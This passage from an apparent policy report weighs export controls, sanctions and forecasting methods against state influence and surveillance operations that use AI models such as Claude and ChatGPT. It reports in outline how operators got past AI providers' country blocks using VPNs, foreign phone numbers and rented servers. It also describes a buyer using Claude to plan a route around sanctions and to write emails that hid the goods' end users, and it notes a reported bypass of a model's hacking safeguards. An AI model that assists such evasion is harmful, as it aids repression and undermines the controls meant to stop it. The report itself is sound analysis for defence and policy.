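| Chinese police units | ChatGPT, Claude, Facebook Pages bought from spammers | Crime-control licensing; AI companies' refusal to serve China | Perhaps the surveillance, hardly the fake accounts |
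| Arman units | Claude, the Firefox browser | Near-total US embargo; Anthropic's block on Iran | No |
| Social Design Agency and Structura | European servers, Estonian software, Facebook advertisements | US licences for every listed item since April 2022 | No, because they rented what they needed |

Iran is the clearest test because American controls on it could hardly be wider. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, the chart exporters use to check licence requirements by country, refers them to separate embargo rules for Iran. The Arman units still obtained 16 Claude accounts. Their main spying tool was an extension for Firefox, a free browser whose code anyone can download. Browser makers don't need a licence to publish their code, and requiring one would be hard to enforce and would harm everyone else.

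Strict US export controls were already in place when the Kremlin's contractors started Doppelganger. By 8 April 2022, the United States had extended its licence requirements for Russia to every item on its control list (Federal Register, 2025), and the leaked Doppelganger papers begin the following month. The controls targeted Russia's defence, aerospace and maritime industries, and the contractors didn't need to import goods for those industries. A company that rents out a server in Finland ships nothing to Moscow, so hosting providers and domain registrars had more power over this operation than customs officers.

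Russian buyers also get around controls on physical goods. One operator whom Anthropic banned, who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was trying to buy German magnetometers (magnetic field sensors) through a Chinese distributor. In Russian-language briefings, he told his director which European controls applied and proposed a route through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". He also had Claude write emails to suppliers that hid who would use the goods.

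GoLaxy is a harder case to judge. The United States put Sugon, the supercomputer company that invested in GoLaxy, on the Entity List in 2019, before GoLaxy's known work on Hong Kong and Taiwan. The suspended ownership rule would reach GoLaxy only if listed entities together owned at least half of it. GoLaxy's own staff complained about shortages of IP addresses and of resources for raising accounts, which no export control covers. Less computing power would have slowed the collection and profiling software, the part of its work where the evidence of reuse from domestic work is strongest.

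The 2024 proposals would cover the police better than any existing rule because they would apply to police as buyers, whatever the product. They could block sales of the storage and analysis software that the Associated Press found in Xinjiang, and any maintenance by American engineers, but Chinese suppliers can now replace most of that. The proposals would do little to hinder the 912 group, whose officers used laptops, a translation tool and free social media accounts to pose as Americans.

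### Models that run on the user's own machines

The police-linked ChatGPT user whose plan against Japan's prime minister went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help also claimed that provincial teams were testing local models. One monthly report listed DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, but it had earlier caught Chinese users who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails.

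Axios reported that other banned users have moved to open models. Some operators use both kinds of model at once. For example, a Chinese defence researcher building software to suppress air defences ran a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude.

A licence requirement can do little about published model weights. American law doesn't govern what DeepSeek publishes in China, and an American company that has released a model's weights can't withdraw the copies. The Qianyue monitoring tool, for example, used a version of Meta's Llama. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it didn't cover published weights, and the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

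The other option is to restrict the chips that run the models. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found restricted Nvidia chips still arriving through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. It also examined the owners of a chip importer worth $4.6 billion that American officials were already investigating. Chip controls matter a great deal for training large models, but much less for a police office that wants short comments in Japanese, which small open models can write on ordinary hardware.

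### Hosted models as a control point

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see a user's requests, refuse them and close the account. On 12 June 2026 the US government tried to turn that power into an export control. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces the letter to a US company's warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

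The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for every user. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter allowed approved organisations and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

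The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case of the department treating an AI model itself as controlled technology. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS the power the letter relied on. The letter cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners everywhere. One customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

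The government had not published the order when it took effect, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee no other agency had reviewed the controls or needed to. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts AI governance worldwide.

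The order was a response to hacking and would not have affected the influence and surveillance cases, because those operators used Anthropic's less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. For some time, models weaker than the best available have been able to write a briefing on a protest march or a batch of fake comments.

Blocking whole countries is a milder form of access control that Anthropic already uses. Iranian propaganda staff got past the block with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, and a Russian team building drone software used rented servers abroad. Stricter identity checks would catch some of these people, but they would also require ordinary users, including dissidents with good reason to refuse, to give identity documents to a foreign company.

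A tighter block on hosted access could also reduce what outsiders learn about state operators. Much of what they know about the Arman units and the Chinese cyber police comes from those groups' use of Claude, and the account of "cyber special operations" comes from use of ChatGPT. Outsiders lose this evidence when an operator moves to a local model. Bans still hinder operators somewhat, since they lose a good tool and have to set up another. But a rule strict enough to drive every state user away would also end the best source of evidence about them.

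### How far to widen the controls

There is a case for wider controls even if they do not reduce foreign influence operations. People in Xinjiang or Myanmar are better off if a Western company cannot help the police find them, even if the police later buy a Chinese substitute. BIS justified its 2024 proposals on these human rights grounds, and Thea Rozman Kendler, then the official responsible for export controls, said they would also stop hack-for-hire businesses from getting around existing rules. The delay and expense that controls cause can also matter, particularly for a seller as short of money as GoLaxy was.

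Licensing would also create records. The public learned of Thales's contract with Geedge from a leak, but the French government would have known much earlier from a licence application. Tech Policy Press's *US Commerce Department Steps Up to Protect Human Rights* recommends that BIS publish its licence and trade figures every six months, cover more countries, and list crime-control items such as facial recognition separately. It also argues that other governments need to adopt similar rules because the market is global. Companies in Canada, Taiwan, France and Germany were part of these supply chains.

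Opponents can point to earlier controls that restricted the wrong people. When the Wassenaar states restricted "intrusion software" in 2013, security researchers warned that the wording covered tools they used to find and report flaws. The United States proposed a strict version in 2015, withdrew it after researchers objected, and did not issue a final rule until 2021. The shutdown of Anthropic's models, which lasted almost three weeks for ordinary users, is a more recent example. Iranians have had the same problem for years, and Washington has had to write exemptions so that companies can legally offer them the messaging apps and VPNs they use to get around state censorship.

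The other objection is that controls are hard to enforce, especially on general-purpose products, because inspectors cannot follow every server through a chain of resellers. China also showed in 2025 that it would retaliate against controls covering thousands of its companies at once, and the United States backed down. Restrictions on a small number of specialised products and named police buyers would be easier to enforce and to defend in a trade dispute. They would make Western companies less complicit in repression, but would barely affect operators who rent servers, buy accounts and download models.

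## Choosing whom to sanction

A sanctions designation restricts almost every dealing with the person or body it names, including renting it a server or paying its translators, whereas export controls restrict what a state's contractors can buy. Governments also choose whom to designate one at a time, so they could designate a domestic propaganda office before it has done anything abroad.

### How a designation works

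In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctions a target by finding that it meets the criteria in an executive order and adding it to a public list. No court has to approve the decision first. Americans must then freeze any of the target's property they hold and report it to OFAC. Without a licence, they can't pay the target, supply it or accept anything from it. The freeze also covers any company in which listed parties together own at least half.

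A Moscow PR agency seldom keeps money in New York, so losing access to services matters more to it than having its assets frozen. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the effects on Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in 2025. Her Amazon account closed, her credit card stopped working and her Microsoft-hosted email would not load. Someone who lives in Moscow, earns roubles and uses Russian email would notice much less.

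British sanctions can combine an asset freeze with a travel ban and a bar on running companies. Some also include "Internet Services Sanctions", which require social media services, internet providers and app stores to take reasonable steps to keep a listed person's content from British users. An example is the *Sanctions Notice* (2026) from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) on ten people added on 13 July, whom the UK government describes as affiliates of Rybar, the Russian Telegram network. These sanctions restrict access to an audience instead of money, and they suit a brand such as Rybar. They do little about fake accounts, because a platform has to know who runs an account before it can apply the rule.

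### Which ground fits which conduct

Every listing needs a legal ground, and the grounds differ in how early a government can use them.

| Conduct | Main US ground | Examples | Usable before any foreign work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election interference | Executive Order 13848 | Cognitive Design Production Center, Center for Geopolitical Expertise | No |
| Malicious cyber activity | Executive Order 13694 | An Iranian hacking group, August 2026 | Hardly ever |
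| Human rights abuse | Executive Orders 13553 and 13606, for Iran | Iran's intelligence ministry, Net Peygard Samavat | Yes |
| Acting for a sanctioned government | Executive Order 14024, for Russia | ANO Dialog, Social Design Agency | Yes |
| Working in a named sector | Executive Order 13902, for Iran | Hong Kong companies that move Iranian money | Yes |

The election order covers foreign interference in American elections, so Dialog's work for Russian governors could not trigger it. The human rights orders can reach purely domestic repression. The Russian order requires even less, because acting for the Russian government is enough. The U.S. Treasury Department listed Dialog on that ground, although most of its account of the organisation concerned counterfeit documents, deepfakes and bots. Dialog had met that test since the order took effect in April 2021, regardless of what it was doing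 abroad.

Washington has no such order for China, so it can sanction a Chinese contractor only for something the contractor did or helped with. It can use its worldwide human rights order, as it did in July 2020 against the police authority in Xinjiang. A separate order from 2021 lets the Treasury name companies in China's surveillance technology sector, but this only stops Americans from trading in their securities. That might affect a publicly listed vendor such as Beijing TRS more than it would GoLaxy.

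The British government relies heavily on two grounds for sanctions, destabilising Ukraine and being a body affiliated with the Russian government. In May 2026 it used the first ground to sanction people whose employer had also planned to change who governs Armenia. According to Faridzadeh in *Legal Brief*, the European Union already had sanctions for Russian destabilisation and added a framework for "so-called hybrid threats" in October 2024.

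Governments can sanction one target on several grounds. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, the United States has listed Iran's intelligence ministry for cyber activity, support for terrorist groups, serious human rights abuses and the wrongful detention of Americans. One ground would be enough to freeze its assets. The additional grounds put the accusations on record and make the listing harder to undo, since a deal that settled the detention cases would leave the other three in place.

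### How long each listing took

The table measures from the earliest known work to the first sanctions listing by the United States, Britain or the European Union.

| Body | Domestic work known from | Foreign work known from | First listing | Delay after domestic work | Delay after foreign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | May 2013 | April 2014 | US, March 2018 | 4 years 10 months | 3 years 11 months |
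| ANO Dialog | 2019 | July 2022 | EU, July 2023 | About 4 years | 1 year |
| Social Design Agency | None known | May 2022 | EU, July 2023 | Cannot be calculated | 14 months |
| Emennet Pasargad | Undated | Late 2018 | US, February 2019 | Cannot be calculated | A few months |
| GoLaxy | 2009 | 2020 | None found | 17 years so far | 6 years so far |
| Geedge Networks | 2018, when founded | Sales only | None found | 8 years so far | Does not apply |

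The United States sanctioned the Social Design Agency (SDA) in March 2024 and Dialog that September, about five years after Dialog was founded. Britain sanctioned both in October 2024. Allies also don't always sanction the same people. Vladimir Tabak, Dialog's director general, was on the American list for 20 months before Britain added him.

GoLaxy and Geedge do not appear to be under American, British or EU sanctions as of early December 2026. Western governments have sanctioned other Chinese contractors, but for hacking. The Record's *British government sanctions Russian and Chinese groups over information warfare* covers the December 2025 sanctions on groups including i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the country's police and intelligence services.

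The delays between foreign influence operations and sanctions got shorter between 2018 and 2023, partly because the law changed. The American cyber order did not cover tampering with information to undermine elections until December 2016, and the order written for election interference dates from September 2018. The troll factory had a department targeting Americans more than two years before the United States had a suitable legal basis for sanctioning it.

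By the same check, Washington could have gained at most fifteen months by listing Dialog early under the Russia sanctions order. That is the time between the order and the fake posts of July 2022, Dialog's first known foreign work. Dialog was founded three years before those posts, but in 2019 it was a Moscow city project that collected complaints, and the order did not yet exist.

The case of Emennet Pasargad comes closest to testing early sanctions. The United States sanctioned the company, then called Net Peygard Samavat, under a human rights order nineteen months before its hackers probed American voter websites. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with the company, but it had no need to deal with them openly, and it responded by changing its name. The Treasury sanctioned it again in 2021 and, according to Faridzadeh, sanctioned six people who worked for it in a further round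 in 2024.

### Britain's list of 11 May 2026

On 11 May 2026 the UK government sanctioned 85 people and organisations, some of them for deporting Ukrainian children. It classed 56 of them as "interference actors", of whom 49 were employees of the SDA, including writers and translators. The other seven were Tabak and a colleague at Dialog, two Kremlin-backed institutes and three replacements for bodies already under sanctions.

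According to the UK government, the SDA interferes in other former Soviet states through a new vehicle, ANO Strategic Communications Caspian 2030. The timing is consistent with an attempt to get around the 2024 sanctions listing, but an agency seeking influence around the Caspian might have chosen a local-sounding name anyway.

The two websites are a clearer case. Britain listed Euromore and Golos in December 2025 as outlets that hid their ties to the Russian state, and both stopped regular work. By May, Britain had listed Euroview and Govorit as their respective successors. The first listing still had some effect, since whoever ran the sites presumably lost some readers and search rankings by changing addresses. The British government has published no audience figures for either pair, which would show how large that loss was.

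Sanctions can also name individual employees. A propagandist who writes good German is harder to replace than a website, which can be set up in an afternoon. Britain has now listed 66 people connected with the SDA. A travel ban might deter a young graduate considering a well-paid writing job more than an asset freeze deters a company with no accounts to freeze. This is plausible but untested, as nobody has reported an employee resigning or an applicant turning down a job because of the sanctions. Language models also make the translators easier to replace.

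### The hosting company

Governments can also sanction the suppliers of influence operations. AEZA, a St Petersburg company, hosted much of the infrastructure behind Doppelganger, and the United States sanctioned it on 1 July 2025, along with a British subsidiary, two other companies and four people. The Insider's *U.S. sanctions AEZA Group for supporting pro-Kremlin disinformation network Doppelgänger* presents this as punishment for the propaganda, but AEZA's servers also carried well-known malware, and the Treasury's case concentrated on its cybercriminal customers. Sanctions on cybercrime grounds thus also hit a supplier of an influence operation. Russian police had detained AEZA's chief executive that April in a drug trafficking case.

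On 20 July, the security company Silent Push detected blocks of AEZA's internet addresses moving to a network run by Hypercore. The United States and Britain listed Hypercore as a front for AEZA in November, The Record reports. Britain listed AEZA itself the same month for providing the SDA with "bulletproof" hosting, in which the host ignores complaints (Mayer Brown, 2025). AEZA started moving in less than three weeks, and the two governments took about four months to list Hypercore.

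CircleID's *RIPE NCC Freezes Internet Number Resources Under EU Sanctions* explains why the bodies that hand out internet addresses don't stop this. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, is in the Netherlands and follows EU sanctions. In October 2026 it reported freezing the resources of 28 newly identified holders. These holders can't obtain new addresses or transfer the ones they have, but they can keep using them, because the registry doesn't control how networks route traffic to one another. Routing through a second company's network, as AEZA did, need not involve any transfer in the registry's records.

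### Iran's technology sector

The United States took the broadest approach yet on 24 August 2026, when OFAC (2026) extended Executive Order 13902 to five more sectors of the Iranian economy, including technology. It declared that "any person determined to operate in these sectors shall be subject to sanctions". OFAC can therefore sanction a company for operating in one of these sectors, without showing that it hacked, censored or deceived anyone.

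International Trade Insights (2026) notes that OFAC decides case by case whom to name, although the wording sounds automatic, and that it did not define any of the sectors. Cleary's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that OFAC has not yet defined "operating" in the new sectors. In other contexts the term has included production, sales, financing and procurement. On that reading, a programmer who builds surveillance software for the police and one who runs a small web-design business in Shiraz are equally exposed to sanctions.

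The step adds little against the known Iranian operators, since Washington could already list the propaganda offices and Emennet Pasargad on several grounds, but it matters more for their suppliers elsewhere. A foreign company can now face sanctions for dealings with Iran's technology sector that involve no Americans, American goods or dollars, and a foreign bank that knowingly handles significant payments for a company listed under the order can lose its accounts at American banks. These threats could affect a Chinese company selling Chinese filtering equipment to Tehran, which American export rules could hardly touch.

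The Treasury justified the technology determination by citing Iran's weapons programmes and did not mention surveillance or propaganda. On the same day it suspended licences that had let Iranians receive certain personal payments from relatives in the United States and let American universities enrol students living in Iran. Cleary calls this a notable departure from a long policy of keeping educational and cultural channels open. Those channels served ordinary Iranians, whom the Arman units watch.

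### What listing changes

The U.S. Treasury Department describes sanctions as a way to bring about "a positive change in behavior", not as a punishment. Influence operations have changed a lot, but few of those changes have been positive.

The United States has sanctioned some targets more than once. In September 2019, eighteen months after first listing the troll factory, the Treasury sanctioned it again for trying to influence the 2018 American midterm elections. The United States listed Behzad Mesri in 2018 over the attempted extortion of an American media company, and again in 2019 for acting on behalf of Net Peygard Samavat. The Treasury now says that since at least summer 2023, after both listings, Mesri has helped lead a group that stole data from American energy, defence and healthcare companies.

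The best measured case is the Czech edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that the European Union banned in 2022. DFRLab's *How Sputnik Czechia's successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* describes how its followers moved to a Telegram channel, neČT24, and later to a website, 42TČen. The Czech domain registry blocked the site's address in August 2023 because the owner, registered as Jiří Novák, had not supplied enough information. The site then moved to a .com address registered in Serbia, with American name servers and a Bulgarian host.

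Its content changed too. The site averaged 225 stories a month for most of 2023, many of them copied from Russian sources, but from January 2024 it published fewer than 30 a month. Most were interviews with Czech and Slovak politicians and commentators whose views suited it. DFRLab found that only ten of 777 articles cited Russian sources. The Telegram channel posts less than half as often as at its peak in July 2022, but other channels forward its posts more. Output fell under pressure, but what was left may have become more persuasive, since Czech readers are more likely to be persuaded by a Czech politician than by a Russian ministry. DFRLab can't establish that the sanctions caused the shift, and it found no coordinated network of fake accounts spreading the material.

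The listings that worked fastest targeted organisations that operated openly. Autistici/Inventati, an Italian host popular with activists, had run for 25 years when the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation for supporting the anti-fascist movement antifa. By Whittaker's account, it lost its donations and its .org address within days. Whittaker also reports that its Italian bank condemned the decision but froze its account because refusing could have ruined the bank. The host announced its closure on 6 September 2026, without a police raid, an arrest or a court order. Sandvine, a Canadian firm that the US put on its Entity List, also yielded to the pressure within months. Both depended on Western banks, registries or customers.

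A sanctions designation does the most damage to an open organisation with Western ties and the least to a covert one whose client is the Kremlin, which is roughly the reverse of what a government would want.

### Listing before any foreign work

Listing a company early could hinder it before it starts working abroad. GoLaxy sold monitoring to officials for about eleven years before its first known foreign work, and a listing in 2015, for example, might have made American and European partners wary while the company was still small. Early listing could also make it harder for a foreign campaign to appear respectable. Dialog needs real journalists and institutions to join its Global Fact-Checking Network, and a sanctions listing is a good reason for them to decline.

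However, a government acting in 2015 could not have distinguished GoLaxy from the many other vendors that monitored local scandals for Chinese officials. Those vendors' customers include hospitals, courts, universities and tax offices. Some sanctions orders let OFAC list anyone who supports a listed party, so a hospital paying for its monitoring subscription would in theory be at risk. Washington would be unlikely to list a hospital, but a cautious foreign bank might refuse to deal with one. Listing the whole industry would punish many companies for what a few later did, and China has already retaliated once against controls on that scale.

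An early listing also gives its target no conduct to stop. Dialog could abandon its bots, but it can't stop being an arm of the Russian state, which was the legal ground for listing it. Broader legal grounds are also easier to abuse, as the cases of the judge and the Italian host show. If a government may list a body for what it could do later, the only real limit is the judgement of its officials.

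Human rights grounds avoid most of these problems. A police unit that puts an exile's father under house arrest, or a firm that knowingly builds the system for finding him, has already done enough to justify a listing, so no one needs to predict whether it will target foreign voters. The listing can come years before any foreign campaign and remains fair if none follows. This approach would cover the Arman units and the Xinjiang project at Geedge, where the published evidence is detailed. It would miss the Social Design Agency, which has no known domestic record, and leave alone the company that counts complaints for a county hospital.

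## Forecasting which domestic systems will be used abroad

To act before a domestic system is used abroad, a government has to distinguish it from the many that never will be. The cases suggest six warning signs. All six are easy to find in hindsight, so the table also gives the date when an outsider could first have seen each one.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Visible to outsiders | Lead over the foreign work |
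|---|---|---|---|
| A tender that asks for foreign platforms | Tiananmen Square's management committee | 2019 | No foreign campaign known to have followed |
| Foreign-language features | Iranian propaganda offices' plan for 20 languages | September 2026 | None |
| Bulk creation of fake accounts | A brochure from S2T, the surveillance vendor | February 2023 | Over three years |
| Military or intelligence clients | GoLaxy's client page | By February 2018 | About two years |
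| A new political master | Former Kremlin officials running ANO Dialog | 2019 | About three years |
| Staff in occupied or neighbouring territory | Dialog's centres in occupied Ukraine | Undated | Probably none |

Only the brochure, the client page and the change of leadership came early enough to help.

Tenders are the easiest sign to collect that a domestic system will be used abroad, but they are also the least informative. A small Chinese city may want a vendor to monitor X and Facebook only to find complaints by its own residents. A stricter test would count only tenders that require posts in another country's language or accounts that pass as foreigners. That test would exclude the Tiananmen Square committee's tender, which was for Chinese-language posts about the square.

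A vendor's client list is more informative, but the vendor can take it down, as GoLaxy did with its references to national security work. The archived page that Ohlberg cites for GoLaxy's security and military clients dates from February 2018, two years before the company's first known foreign work. This indicator also flags Beijing TRS, which has no confirmed foreign campaign.

Research partnerships may work similarly. Anting, a company in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, advertises "close cooperation" with a cybersecurity school at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which has an established role in defence research. According to Ohlberg, the company and the school study autonomous systems for intervening on social media, including X. Eefung, from Hunan, has a joint data centre with the military's National University of Defense Technology. Both companies are worth investigating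 further, though nobody has publicly tied either to a foreign campaign.

S2T's brochure gave the longest advance warning. Journalists found it in leaked Colombian military files more than three years before Anthropic banned an account that was apparently working for S2T and doing work that closely matched the brochure. But S2T sells to foreign governments and did not grow out of a system for controlling its own country's citizens.

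In 2019, Dialog's leadership would have been a fair clue that it would be used abroad. But the same clue would have pointed to the Internet Development Institute after Alexei Goreslavsky, Dialog's first head, moved there, and the institute is not known to run fake accounts abroad. Dialog's centres in occupied Ukraine probably opened too late to help forecast its first fake posts for foreigners, in July 2022, but they might have helped forecast its plans for Armenia.

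By the time the Iranian plan came to light, its users were already writing in six languages, so it could not have been used to predict the move abroad. It does suggest that material in up to 14 more languages will follow.

OpenAI's proposal to judge influence operations by institutional capacity is more useful for forecasting them than for measuring their success, because staff, accounts and routines exist before a campaign begins.

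### A worked example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose 200 companies sell opinion monitoring and 10 of them also run foreign operations. A company picked at random would have a 5 percent chance of being one of the 10. Now suppose a warning sign, such as a military client, appears at 8 of those 10 and at 19 of the other 190.

The sign flags 27 companies, 8 of which are operators, so a flagged company has about a 30 percent chance of being an operator. That is six times the chance for a company picked at random, but the other 19 are false alarms. Although the sign is eight times as common among operators as among other companies (80 percent against 10 percent), most flagged companies are not operators because other companies outnumber operators 19 to 1.

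The sign is more useful for ruling companies out than for identifying operators. Only two of the 173 companies without it, about 1 percent, are operators.

Nobody knows the real share of operators, because investigators mostly find domestic systems by working back from foreign operations. If only 2 of the 200 companies were operators, the same sign would flag on average 1.6 of them and 19.8 of the others, and the chance that a flagged company is an operator would fall to about 7 percent.

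Together with the first, a second sign that is equally accurate and unrelated to it would raise the original 30 percent to 77 percent. But real signs are rarely unrelated. A company with military clients is more likely to cover foreign platforms because those clients ask for it, so the second sign would raise the probability by less than this calculation gives.

A 30 percent chance of use abroad justifies reading 27 companies' tenders and job advertisements, but not sanctioning the companies, since most of them would have done nothing abroad.

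### How AI changes the forecast

Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that AI changes the cost of surveillance more than its targets. If he is right, the targets remain fairly easy to predict. In nearly every surveillance case that Anthropic described in September 2026, state-aligned operators targeted dissidents and diaspora communities that the same governments had pursued for years.

Predicting when a domestic system will be used abroad is getting harder. The troll factory, Dialog and GoLaxy took years to turn outward, and presumably spent some of that time hiring people and building tools. Language models shorten both jobs, especially for Chinese contractors short of foreign-language staff. Less hiring also leaves fewer traces, such as job advertisements, payments to translators and recruits who later talk to journalists. Anyone watching Chinese contractors for newly hired Arabic speakers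 would have missed the recruitment operation in Syria, whose operator spoke no Arabic.

Forecasters who watch only police units and propaganda offices will miss individuals and small teams, who can now do work that once took a workforce. One example is the consultant who designed Mali's phone-interception platform. In propaganda, Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh using 29 Claude accounts to run a fake news operation for supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A program requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and a script scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube a month ahead. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

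Techniques also spread quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had seen the same approach in every class of hacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Influence operations may not spread that fast, but a forecast based on the time lags in older cases will probably come too late.

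AI does little to supply phone numbers, internet addresses and old accounts. As language becomes less of an obstacle, bulk purchases of these become a better warning sign than foreign-language hiring.

Hosted models can also give earlier warning, as they did when Anthropic caught the S2T project at the pilot stage. But an operator that disappears from Claude or ChatGPT may be continuing with a model on its own machines.

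### What a forecaster can read

AI companies' threat reports come closest to early warning, but they appear months after the events. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered accounts it had banned as early as December 2025 and came ten months after its previous one. Publication is also voluntary. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) urges AI and social media companies to publish such reports regularly, with details of each campaign's scale.

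Of these sources, only Chinese procurement notices have the advantage of appearing before the work starts. However, Ohlberg points out that military and intelligence units typically don't disclose detailed purchases. The records are therefore least detailed for the customers most likely to work abroad. A notice also shows only what an office asked for, which may differ from what the vendor delivered.

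Leaks contain details that notices lack, but they arrive late and by chance. Most of the dated GoLaxy files were already years old when researchers received them. Such leaks are very useful for learning which signs to look for, but of little use for detecting the same company early.

Country rankings are the easiest source to use but the least suited to forecasting which systems will be used abroad. Recorded Future grades 193 countries on their surveillance capabilities, their record of using them and the strength of oversight. It rates six as very high risk: Belarus, China, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Recorded Future designed the ranking for business travellers and foreign nationals worried about their phones, so it does not measure influence operations. Myanmar, which buys Chinese filtering equipment, gets the same grade as Russia. The ranking also grades whole countries, so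 it does not help a forecaster who already suspects China decide which of its many vendors to watch.

### The American offices since 2025

Until 2025 the US government was another source of warnings. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reports that during the 2024 campaign the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, and other agencies issued public statements about foreign threats, sometimes more than once a week. CNN (2026) reported that weeks before the election US military hackers also targeted the servers and key staff of at least two Russian companies. The companies kept producing content through election day, though one source said the attack slowed them down.

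The second Trump administration has since closed or shrunk most of the offices that did this work.

| Office | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | About 30 people tracked foreign meddling and passed intelligence to social media companies | Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved it in February 2025 |
| State Department's R/FIMI office | Countered foreign propaganda | The department closed it in April 2025 |
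| ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated the spy agencies' work on foreign influence | ODNI scaled it back from August 2025 and moved its work elsewhere |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Passed intelligence and security help to local election offices | It paused its election work in 2025 and lost about 1,000 staff, over a third of the total |

The staff figure comes from The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes R/FIMI as the 2024 successor to the Global Engagement Center, which the government created in 2011 to counter terrorist propaganda.

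Accounts differ on whether the Foreign Malign Influence Center still exists. CNN reported that it had closed, while ODNI's fact sheet describes "refocusing" its functions. Just Security notes that the law authorising the center does not allow ODNI to close it formally until 2028, but argues that ODNI has crippled it. The administration has accused these programmes of censoring Americans, and ODNI called the center redundant.

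Some monitoring continues. Two officials now jointly coordinate the spy agencies' work on election threats, according to The Record, and the FBI told CNN that its counterintelligence agents still pursue foreign influence cases. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Outsiders hear much less of what the agencies learn. A report to Congress on threats to the November 2026 midterm elections was due in May but arrived in September. Matishak reports that officials then said they would write two more classified reports before the vote and issue no public warnings. Companies may also be hearing less. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who describe weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state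 and industry partners. A government tip can lead a company to a network that its own detection missed, so weaker cooperation probably makes company threat reports weaker too.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Few published forecasts are specific enough to check against events. The 2023 report *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, one of the better ones, predicted that language models would lower the cost of influence operations, bring in new kinds of operators and give an advantage to propagandists for hire. The French, Turkish and Kenyan operators and the one in Bangladesh fit that forecast well. In September 2026, American officials told Congress that AI tools had widened the range of groups trying to influence voters, from the Lebanese militia Hezbollah to others with fewer resources.

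The same report suggested that AI-written messages might also be more persuasive and harder to detect. The campaigns found so far have mostly drawn little engagement, which is evidence against greater persuasiveness. The claim about detection is hard to assess because nobody can count the campaigns that investigators missed.

Election forecasts often confuse foreign influence with interference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* draws on Jessica Brandt, who directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center during the 2024 campaign. It defines influence as trying to shape what voters and candidates think or do, and interference as disrupting the vote or the count. A classified review of 2024 found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, so those who feared vote tampering that year were wrong. Russia, Iran and China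 did run influence campaigns, but the finding does not show whether these changed anyone's mind.

In March 2025 ODNI forecast that foreign powers would keep targeting American voters with the help of AI. The forecast was correct but easy to make, since Russia, at least, had targeted American voters at every election since 2016. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) describes a classified assessment from October 2026 that found influence efforts by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said there was no indication that any of them had the ability or intent to interfere with the voting.

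Emerson Brooking, who studies influence operations at DFRLab, made a bolder forecast in January 2026, telling CNN that foreign governments would be able to use AI "to essentially whisper in the ear of anyone they target" in that year's election cycle. The technology allows this. The Syrian recruitment operation tailored messages to individuals, and the MEK-linked network held conversations in a real activist's name. But neither was talking to American voters, and an exile group, not a government, was behind the second.

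Official reviews that could settle such forecasts are slow to become public. The public version of the review of the 2022 midterms is dated December 2023, and the 2024 review was still classified in late September 2026, nearly two years after the vote.

### Predictions to score at the end of 2027

Each forecast below gives the probability that an event will happen between 6 December 2026 and 31 December 2027. The probabilities are judgements based on the cases. Readers can check their accuracy with a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

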